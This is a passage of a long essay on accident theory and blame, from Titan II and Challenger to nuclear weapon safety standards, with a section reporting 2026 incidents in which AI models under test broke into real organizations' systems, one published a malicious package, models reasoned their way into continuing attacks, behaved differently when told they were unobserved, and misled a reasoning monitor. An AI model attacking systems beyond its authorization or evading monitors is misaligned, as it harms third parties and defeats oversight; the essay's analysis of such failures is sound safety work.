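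The missile held its fuel and oxidizer, which ignite on contact, in separate tanks. As fuel drained out, the lower tank lost pressure and might have collapsed under the weight above it. SAC's checklists had no procedure for this. The launch crew evacuated the control centre, which left nobody to read the gauges. Senior officers at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska took charge of the response. Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, an experienced mechanic, went back in, without permission, to read the tank pressures.

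In the early morning, commanders sent Kennedy and Senior Airman David Livingston into the complex to measure the fuel vapour. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, they then told the men to switch on an exhaust fan. At around 3 a.m. the missile exploded, killing Livingston, injuring 21 others and throwing the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed a short distance away, and no radioactive material escaped.

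Schlosser reports that the Air Force gave Powell a formal punishment short of a court-martial, and Kennedy a letter of reprimand for his unauthorized entry. Kennedy also received a medal for heroism. Powell had broken a rule, and the right wrench might have prevented the accident. But mechanics drop tools, and punishing them does not fix a missile that one dropped tool can destroy. Kennedy's reprimand set a worse example, because he had broken a rule to get information that his commanders needed.

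The Air Force already knew a good deal about the missile's problems. It had put the Titan II on alert in 1963 and kept it in service well past the roughly ten years planners had expected. In January 1978, an oxidizer leak at the same Damascus complex sent a toxic cloud across nearby farmland. That August, another oxidizer leak killed two airmen at a silo near Rock, Kansas. Airmen in Arkansas had told Senator David Pryor's staff about leaks, missing spare parts and long shifts.

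The inquiry into Damascus went beyond Powell. An Air Force review group examined the whole weapon system, judged it basically safe, and recommended improvements. The government retired the last Titan II in 1987. So the first step of the mechanism was incomplete here. The Air Force looked at the design, but it disciplined the mechanics, and nobody received a reprimand for keeping an old, leaking missile in service without enough spare parts.

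### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Reports can also become false even when no accident has happened. At Malmstrom, the base where officers had rigged their missiles in 1962, launch officers took monthly knowledge tests. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that 34 launch officers at one missile base had cheated on tests or known of cheating. Its investigators had found the evidence during an inquiry into illegal drugs. By the end of the month the Air Force suspected 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated because the service treated a score of 90 or 95 as a failure, not because they needed to cheat to pass.

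To anyone higher in the chain of command, a unit full of perfect scores seemed to have no gaps in its training. A test can't show what people need to learn if everyone gets a perfect score, so the demand for perfection defeated the test's purpose. Most of the officers could probably have passed honestly, so the cheating does not prove that they were incompetent.

The Air Force responded differently than it had at Damascus. In March it removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned, although nobody had accused these officers of cheating. It also replaced the scores with a pass or fail grade, which took away the reason to cheat.

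### Four AI test incidents and one contractor

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network and was told that it had no internet access, but it did. Irregular, a company that several developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities, had built the test environments.

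Similar reports followed within weeks:

| Incident | Made public | Who ran the test environment | Cause given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organizations | July 30 | Irregular | A misconfiguration, after a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet | August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute | The model had internet access on purpose |
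| A Meta model broke into another company | August 5 | Irregular | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January | September 9 | Irregular | A misconfiguration and misaligned behaviour |

SecurityWeek identifies Irregular as the partner in all of Anthropic's cases except the British one. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also links Irregular to OpenAI's incident. But the incidents didn't all have the same cause. OpenAI's agent got out through an unknown software flaw, while the other models used a connection that somebody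 had left open.

This is a common-cause failure at the industry level. Two competing developers relied on the same contractor to keep their models off the internet, and the same setup error gave both companies' models access. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that his company had corrected the setup the same day. But the earliest incident was in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July.

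### Did "misconfiguration" end the inquiry?

As an explanation, "misconfiguration" is much like "operator error". It is true, and it identifies a specific fault that someone can fix quickly. Anthropic judged in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, reasoning that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise.

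One result in July seemed encouraging. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was real. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three cases could not establish that.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the incident records, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the reruns, stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck, since it continued the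 attack in most of its reruns.

Anthropic now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 showed mainly recklessness. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

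The British incident should have raised doubts about the first explanation sooner, because the testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and no configuration error could explain what it did. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a stranger's computer, but it can't explain why the model attacked.

So the word did not end Anthropic's inquiry, but it provided a simple story that was repeated even after the evidence no longer supported it. The day after Anthropic published its revised account, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) still said that the environment had misled the model by accident "and the model believed it". In the statement that Reuters quoted in August, Meta named the contractor's error and said it was investigating, but did not explain why its model had exploited a flaw in someone else's service.

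Anthropic also looked further back, at how it trains models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring its staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than its systems could check them. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

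Inquiries into operator error tend to miss this kind of cause because it concerns the pace of work throughout a company. The evidence that it contributed to the break-ins is mixed. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. But the later analysis found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training runs, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

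### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. During its pause in testing, it added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with unprotected models now have to commit to several practices:

- checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed;
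- confirming that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere;
- stating which targets and actions the model may use;
- phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

The last change is small but sensible, because at Irregular the description was false and a model that discovered this had no instruction to stay offline.

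Newer models have done better in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests that are easy to recognize, much as a crew might follow the checklist only when an inspector is present.

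It is still unclear how Anthropic would have learned of the incidents without an outside warning. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar of Texas pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and said it had found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed the January case. Its staff found that case only while collecting records for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

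### Blaming a model, a contractor or a user

At Damascus the Air Force could blame only people. An AI company has more choices, and each one directs attention away from different decisions.

Headlines about "rogue AI" make the model sound like a lone offender. That description has some truth, as Anthropic's later findings show, but it leaves out who trained the model, who removed its usual safeguards for the test and who decided that nobody needed to watch the test live. Retiring or retraining the model may leave all of those decisions in place.

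Irregular made the configuration error, but blaming the contractor overlooks its customers' failure to check whether the environment was sealed before running powerful models in it. Replacing Irregular with another firm would leave a developer just as dependent on someone else's setup. Anthropic mostly avoided shifting the blame by saying that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

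When a customer misuses a released model, the company can blame the customer for breaking its terms of service. Sometimes that is the whole explanation, but it also protects the company's product decisions from scrutiny, such as how much access an agent gets by default and how clearly the company warns users about that access. Kroll and colleagues object to safety methods that make operators and users responsible for noticing danger, because they have the least influence over the design.

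People hide mistakes after seeing others punished, and training can have a comparable effect on a model, which I find more troubling than the choice of whom to blame. Developers correct a model by giving lower rewards for unwanted behaviour that they detect. If they do the same with its written reasoning, the model may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while still behaving badly. Anthropic therefore tries not to train on this reasoning, but found that it had done so by accident in some runs.

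In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Nobody has shown that training caused this. A model does not fear dismissal as an airman does, and Mythos 5's answers to such questions were inconsistent. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A company that judges its models by what they write can get a false record, just as a commander can when crews have stopped reporting.

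### Reporting without punishment

The aviation industry found a partial remedy after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly crashed the same way and reported it to their airline, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an incident on a form. NASA's analysts read it, may call the person for details, and then return the part of the form that shows the person's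 name and contact details. They remove other identifying information, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or the industry to urgent hazards.

The return of the strip also gives the reporter proof of having filed. If the FAA later discovers the violation by other means, it can still record it, but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
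- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the person has had no violation in the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days.

A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. The system gives people something of value in exchange for information the regulator would otherwise rarely get. It can't measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report.

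An equivalent for AI would let an engineer who had left a test machine online report the mistake before a model found the connection. It would need a neutral organization to receive the report and a regulator willing to waive a penalty. METR comes fairly close to being that organization for Anthropic. Its agreement gives it wide access to records, and employees may share confidential information with it. But Anthropic signed the agreement voluntarily, and the agreement concerns incidents the company already knew about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic was separate work on AI-assisted research.

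### What whistleblowers can do

Whistleblower laws protect people from revenge, usually for accusing someone else, often a superior. An engineer who reports her own mistake needs a different protection, from punishment for the mistake.

AI employees had little of either until recently. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, with their vested shares at stake, and dropped the practice after it became public in 2024. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send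 monthly updates to whoever made the report, and inform their directors of reports every quarter.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not protect an ordinary engineer who notices a problem, or the staff of a contractor like Irregular. An open connection on a test machine would probably not have looked like a catastrophic risk in January, when reporting it would have been most useful. The European Union's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect more kinds of workers, including contractors' staff, but they too require something that looks like a breach of the law.

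### Do negligent leaders escape?

Critics of no-fault reporting worry that it lets leaders who ignored warnings escape blame along with the mechanic who dropped a tool. The aviation rules partly address this by granting immunity only to the individual who reports. They also exclude deliberate violations, so an executive who knowingly approved an unsafe schedule could not claim immunity.

The worry is more serious when a company investigates itself. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed to the July incidents and invoked the "blameless postmortem", the software engineering practice of studying a failure without looking for a culprit. This probably helped its engineers speak openly. It also meant that the company accepted responsibility as a whole and did not say, in either its July or its August post, who had decided to rely on a single safeguard or to let training environments be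 produced faster than they were checked.

The cheating case at Malmstrom suggests a better way to divide blame. The Air Force removed commanders who had not cheated themselves, because of the pressure they had put on their officers. It could also have spared any officer who came forward early. Protecting people who report mistakes also makes it easier to hold leaders responsible, because it produces a record of what staff told them and when. At an AI company, someone outside the company would need the power to use that record. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the company pays the penalty, and an executive who ignored a warning may lose nothing.

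## What a record without catastrophe proves

If nothing terrible happens after an executive ignores a warning, the executive can cite that as a defence. The officials who put off refitting old bombs could do the same, because no US nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident.

Leveson and colleagues treat this record as evidence against Perrow, whose chart places nuclear weapons among the systems that should have the most accidents. They also point out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the country was or how well defended the weapons were. In his interview with Drollette, Schlosser credits the skill of the laboratories' engineers, the discipline of the armed services, and "sheer luck". The record offers some evidence of how much was due to luck and how much to safeguards, though less than either side would like.

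### How much the count can show

Suppose that every serious accident with a nuclear weapon has the same chance, p, of causing a nuclear explosion, and that the accidents are independent. The chance that n accidents all pass without an explosion is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so we can look for the value of p at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

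The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 1 in 20 chance. If p were any higher, the chance would be smaller. The 3 in the bound appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's public list, the bound is 3/32, or roughly 9%. At that rate, 32 accidents would cause about three nuclear explosions on average. Schlosser says that 16 of the accidents could not have led to a detonation, in which case they provide no evidence about how well the safeguards worked. Without them the bound rises to 3/16, or about 19%. (The shortcut is less accurate for small numbers, and the exact figure is 17%.)

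This figure is an upper bound. The true chance may have been far lower, and the clean record is some evidence that it was. Sixteen accidents would pass without an explosion 98% of the time if the chance per accident were 1 in 1,000, and 44% of the time if it were 1 in 20. Someone who began by thinking these two chances equally likely should end up about 69% confident in the lower one. But the record is little help in distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, since both make a clean run almost certain. Confirming the military's limit of one in a million per year from experience alone would take about three million years without a detonation.

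The calculation also assumes that the accidents were comparable, but they were not. At Goldsboro, a bomb went through nearly its whole arming sequence, while other bombs on the list had no nuclear material inside. Using the longer list of about 1,000 incidents would reduce the bound to 0.3%, but many of those incidents were trivial, and counting them would not make any bomb safer.

An accidental detonation will happen eventually if its yearly odds stay at the same level above zero, but not necessarily if they fall fast enough. Schlosser's claim that any odds greater than zero mean it will happen eventually is therefore too strong. If the yearly chance is 1% for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance that a detonation ever happens is only about 18%. Schlosser himself thinks that today's weapons are far safer than the old ones, but nothing guarantees that the improvement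 will continue.

### Two readings of a near miss

We can learn more from a near miss than from a quiet year, but people disagree about what the lesson is. The Arm/Safe switch prevented an explosion at Goldsboro, so an engineer could describe the accident as a success for the last safeguard. Schlosser calls the switch rudimentary and says that other identical switches later turned out to be defective. A bomb with one of those switches might have exploded in the same accident. At Grand Forks, the wind kept the fire away from the weapons, so the outcome was due to luck rather than design.

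The number of near misses can't settle the matter, because it depends on how often the safeguards were needed, how well they worked and how many events people reported. Other evidence would help more:

- **What stopped the event.** A safeguard that its designers built for that danger is a sign of strength. A change in the weather is not.
- **Whether it would work again.** Engineers can test identical parts under the same conditions.
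- **How far events got.** Suppose that crews make 1,000 errors and each safeguard stops 90% of what reaches it. About 100 errors should get past the first safeguard and 10 past the second. If 60 get past the second, it is adding little protection and probably shares a weakness with the first.
- **What the organization did next.** If it changed the procedure and the same thing stopped happening, the near miss made it safer.

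Sagan's evidence on the last point favours the pessimists, since US commands repeated many of the risky operations of 1962 in the 1973 alert. The evidence on the first two points is mixed, and nobody has a complete enough list of incidents to apply the third.

The reliability school's own advice to practitioners is rather pessimistic. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes five habits that the school's researchers found in reliable organizations. One is a preoccupation with failure, which leads these organizations to study their near misses and, when nothing has gone wrong for a while, to suspect that they aren't looking hard enough. By this standard, a commander who cites a list of near misses as proof that the system works is not running a high reliability organization.

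### The dispute after 1993

According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), Sagan was the first to present the two schools as rivals. He also labelled one optimistic and the other pessimistic. But the Berkeley researchers had agreed with Perrow that organizations running such hazardous technology should be expected to fail sooner or later, and they wanted to know why some had done so much better than that.

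The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange in 1994. La Porte's contribution, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, described his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's rather than a competitor to it. Bourrier notes that Perrow could have accepted this, but he did not. Perrow's review treated Sagan's book as an enhancement of his own theory, and La Porte and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder. Sagan's reply, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, called for more attention to politics inside and around organizations, as its title suggests.

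Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them. Three senior researchers did make repeated trips of five to ten days to the aircraft carriers over three years, where they learned some of the jobs, and they depended on the Navy's goodwill for access. But Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which has the opposite bias. A researcher living on a ship can see the small daily adjustments that prevent accidents and never get reported. But no officer would have shown a visitor the altered evidence at Malmstrom, which a researcher can find in an archive.

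The way the group chose its cases is a bigger problem. It picked organizations it already believed were reliable and looked for what they had in common. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show that the shared practices caused the good record, because organizations with bad records may have the same practices. SAC was not among the group's cases, so a defender of the school could answer Sagan by saying that SAC had never been a high reliability organization, and could say the same about any other organization after an accident.

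Critics have made a similar charge against Perrow. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no past record, however clean, rules out a future normal accident. His theory is therefore compatible with both eighty years without a detonation and a detonation tomorrow. Perrow maintained his position. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to his later commentary, reports him as saying that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high reliability practices.

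The charge is fair against the claim that an accident will happen one day, but less fair against claims about rates, which people can check. Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with the historical record and find that commercial aircraft have far fewer accidents than their position on the chart implies. Mining, which is relatively low on the chart, has always been dangerous. Sagan's claims about learning can also be tested by checking whether an organization corrects a faulty procedure after a near miss.

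In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Sagan replaced Perrow's theory instead of extending it when he added group interests and power. Bourrier reports that Hopkins later denied that even Three Mile Island was a normal accident. If Hopkins is right, Sagan's evidence supports a theory about how organizations behave more than one about complexity and coupling. That would not weaken the findings about secrecy, goal conflict and blame, which do not depend on Perrow's chart.

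Some researchers, including Jos Rijpma and William Bain, came to treat the two theories as complementary. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, still lists the dispute among the field's main debates and describes its core arguments as well known. A longer record without catastrophe won't settle the dispute, because both theories can already explain such a record.

### How a warning becomes normal

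The people running a hazardous system have to decide whether to continue while scholars still argue about what a clean record means. Diane Vaughan's book on the *Challenger* disaster studied how they make this decision and called the process the normalization of deviance. An organization breaches a safety norm, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions its members come to accept the breach.

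Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, retell the case of the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers found erosion on the seals after earlier flights and documented it openly. But the shuttle came back each time, and NASA took each safe return as a sign that the erosion was tolerable. Engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but as the launch schedule slipped, anyone who wanted to delay a flight increasingly had to show that it was unsafe.

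On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because they feared the boosters' seals would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. The flights with eroded seals were weaker evidence of safety than flights without erosion, because a part had behaved in a way its designers had not intended.

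In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Normalization therefore differs from the goal conflicts at SAC, where generals who kept bombers in the air knew they were accepting some risk. In a normalized system, people no longer see a risk to weigh. The NATO crews who pulled out arming wires while unloading bombs look more like an example of normalization. Schlosser calls some of these crews "very casual", and a crew that had done this several times without an explosion would have had little reason to think it was dangerous.

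### Is this happening at AI companies?

Emilio Barkett, Daniel Graham and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and find a counterpart for each:

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A slipping schedule led NASA to demand proof that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay |
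| False assurance from prior success | Each safe flight with eroded seals made the next one easier to approve | Good test results and uneventful releases count in favour of the next model |
| Structural secrecy | Staff at Three Mile Island dealt with anomalies informally and did not report them for analysis | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

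Barkett and colleagues argue that one mechanism tended to stand out in the earlier disasters, whereas AI companies have all four at once. The companies are also young. NASA drifted from mature procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but AI developers are still writing their norms. A practice that an older industry would consider a breach may therefore become the standard.

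This last point also makes the theory harder to apply, because a company can't drift from a norm that never existed. The clearest norms are the companies' published safety policies, and a company can rewrite those whenever it likes.

The historical cases have the opposite selection problem to the Berkeley group's. Barkett and colleagues chose three organizations that had disasters, so, as they acknowledge, their paper cannot show how many others had the same four mechanisms and stayed safe. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, aviation and healthcare. If the process is that common, it must often occur without ending in catastrophe, and finding it at an AI company would not be enough to predict one.

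Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence on AI. They cite safety researchers who resigned, companies that revised their policies, and models that did well on tests but behaved worse in use. All of this fits normalization, but it also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. As they write, "consistency is not proof". They also concede that AI companies know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They respond that knowing about a danger doesn't stop the drift if the organization's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

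The paper suggests studying how companies revise their safety policies over time to tell whether they are learning or normalizing deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the policy language should become more permissive.

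Two changes from 2026 show how this might work. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave competition as a reason, which counts towards normalization. After a model escaped in September, OpenAI expanded its safety cases to cover attacks by its own agents, which counts towards learning. But Anthropic announced and argued for its change, while the drift that Vaughan described happens without anyone deciding on it. The test may therefore misclassify ordinary competitive pressure as normalization.

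Timing is another problem. If rivals release a notable model every two weeks on average, at random times, a policy revision has an 88% chance of coming within 30 days after a rival's release, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers would have to show that revisions come that soon after a release more than 88% of the time. They would also need to judge the reasons for each change, because a company can loosen a rule after learning that it was useless. The companies' revision histories are public, so researchers could start this work now.

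### Building AI companies to be reliable

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was more hopeful in his 2018 paper. He thought organizations using AI in high-risk settings could avoid catastrophe if they became high reliability organizations, with the AI system as part of the team. Such organizations are preoccupied with failure, avoid simple explanations, closely watch current operations, practise dealing with surprises and let anyone halt the work.

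The first is to design AI systems that support these habits by monitoring their own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and by combining several different models so that one model's error does less damage. Combining models now seems less promising than it did in 2018, because later work found that even models from different companies often fail on the same cases.

The second lesson is that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. Dietterich's example is a face recognition system that police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. At an event, a person could check every match, but an officer with the same software in a body camera has no time to check when facing someone who may be armed.

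His third lesson is that AI systems should watch the human organization for signs of overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to stop operations. This raises the question of who would check the AI system's judgment. It also assumes that the system is on the organization's side, which is hard to take for granted after the break-ins of 2026.

A later forum post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, asks whether the school's principles would work for researchers developing dangerous models at AI companies. Its author found some of them useful, such as tracking failures and auditing current practice, but saw a large difference in feedback. A mistake on a carrier or in a control tower usually has visible consequences soon, while a mistake in AI research may not. The author thought that designing new aircraft might be a better comparison than landing them every day, but had not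 found research on it. In a later review of the post, the author said that about eight hours of work had not produced a clear model of how high reliability comes about.

The post also describes the best-known attempt to apply the principles in another field. According to a report it cites, one hospital programme reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years. The author was impressed but rightly sceptical. Staff reported the events and specialists at the hospital decided which to investigate, so a zero could reflect safer care, less reporting or a narrower definition of "serious". Bourrier doubts that a hospital can be a high reliability organization, and complains that the term has become a marketing label.

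Leveson and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that the model fits AI developers. The organizations the Berkeley group studied knew almost everything technical about their work, and their technology was stable. Carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November, and no developer fully understands its own models. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of a peacetime carrier exercise, because the crew could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much.

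Giving everyone the authority to stop an operation should transfer well to AI developers. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the sailor can only change things in the safe direction, and the sky around the ship is usually empty. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to other aircraft taking off. Stopping an AI agent's test run is much like aborting a landing on a carrier, so a developer could let any engineer do it. Shutting down a model that customers use to defend their networks is more like aborting a landing at the busy airport, so the decision needs someone who can see the whole situation.

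### When each model differs from the last

A company that has released 20 models without a disaster can't justifiably use the 3/n rule to draw even the weak conclusion that the risk per release is below 15%. The rule requires comparable trials, and developers release a new model mainly because it can do things that the previous one couldn't.

As an invented example, suppose that a company's first model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the chance doubles with each release. There would be a 97% chance that the first five models caused no catastrophe, but about a 71% chance that at least one of the next five did. A company whose risk stayed at 0.1% would be only slightly more likely to have a clean record after five models, so nobody could tell the two companies apart from their records. Better safeguards could also make the risk fall, and nobody could tell that from a clean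 record either.

A single AI model can build up a much larger record. If it completes ten million tasks without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in ten million per task. This is real evidence about ordinary use, but at that rate a billion more tasks could still bring 300 catastrophes. The tasks also aren't independent, because every copy of the model has the same flaws. A flaw that appears only in a new situation, such as access to a new kind of system, could stay hidden through any number of ordinary tasks and then affect every copy at once.

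Outsiders can use past releases to test a company's predictions. Before a release, a developer could publish how often it expects the model to exceed its permissions or get past a safeguard, then compare the forecast with what happens. Several accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the next one, even for a different model, though less so if the new model were far more capable. Outsiders can't make this check if a company reports only that nothing terrible happened. This fits with Barkett and colleagues' recommendation to treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and to require fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

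A clean record therefore gives AI developers false comfort too, and it is even weaker evidence of safety for them than it was for SAC, whose bombs stayed the same for years at a time. But developers can measure how much luck was involved in a recorded incident by rerunning it many times, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. SAC could not crash the Goldsboro bomber again to see how often the switch would hold.

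## How the hazard is defined and measured

The hazard is what engineers call an unintended nuclear yield, a release of nuclear energy that nobody ordered. People disagree about what the clean record of US nuclear weapons proves, but they agree that such a release would have ended it. An accident either produces an unintended yield or it doesn't, and instruments can detect the difference. Frontier AI developers have no single event like this to design against, which makes it harder for them to decide what to measure, when to stop work and what would count as proof of safety.

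### One in a million of what?

The military knew what event it wanted to prevent but struggled to state how much risk it would accept. In the 1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation from random component failure to 1 in 1,000,000 during storage, transport, handling and maintenance. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the number had no unit. As Stevens recounts, it could have meant the risk per weapon, per type of weapon or per year for the whole stockpile.

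Walske worked out what would follow if it meant each weapon. With about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100, which no political leader could accept. Sandia's engineers had actually been aiming for 1 in a million per accident. On March 14, 1968, Walske issued new standards that gave each number a unit:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
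|---|---|
| Normal environments before launch, such as ordinary storage and transport | 1 in 1,000,000,000 over a warhead's lifetime |
| Abnormal environments before launch, such as a fire or a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 per warhead, for each accident or exposure |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

These limits applied to single warheads, unlike the yearly limit from the same period, which covered the whole arsenal. Under the first limit, 10,000 weapons would carry a combined risk of 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes, which Walske and the engineers thought was probably acceptable. That figure excludes accidents. If 32 accidents, the number on the Pentagon's public list, each involved one weapon, their combined risk would be 32 in a million, about three times the risk from everyday operation.

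The standards defined an abnormal environment as one in which the military no longer expected the weapon to work reliably. A bomb caught in a fire therefore did not have to work afterward, as long as it did not explode. This eased the always/never dilemma, because designers could give up reliability in accidents while keeping it in normal conditions.

Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the standards to add to the time or cost of developing weapons. This was optimistic, since nobody yet knew how to show that a bomb met them.

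The numbers also covered only nuclear detonation. Stevens soon asked a small group at Sandia what risk of scattering plutonium the public might accept. The group concluded that any numerical goal would have to be so strict that designers could not tolerate it. The group found it especially hard to set a number for deliberate unauthorized acts, where somebody might be trying to cause harm, and it stopped work.

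### Why Sandia's engineers distrusted the numbers

Stevens took charge of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968. Military contractors were claiming accident probabilities of 1 in 10 billion or less based on fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how small failures could combine into an accident. Stevens thought these figures were worthless because nobody had enough data on how weapon parts fail in crashes and fires.

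His staff also tried to find every way a circuit could fail. To keep the work unclassified, they invented an electric stove whose switches resembled those in early nuclear weapons, then analyzed it on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. Even the stove could fail in far too many ways for anyone to check them all.

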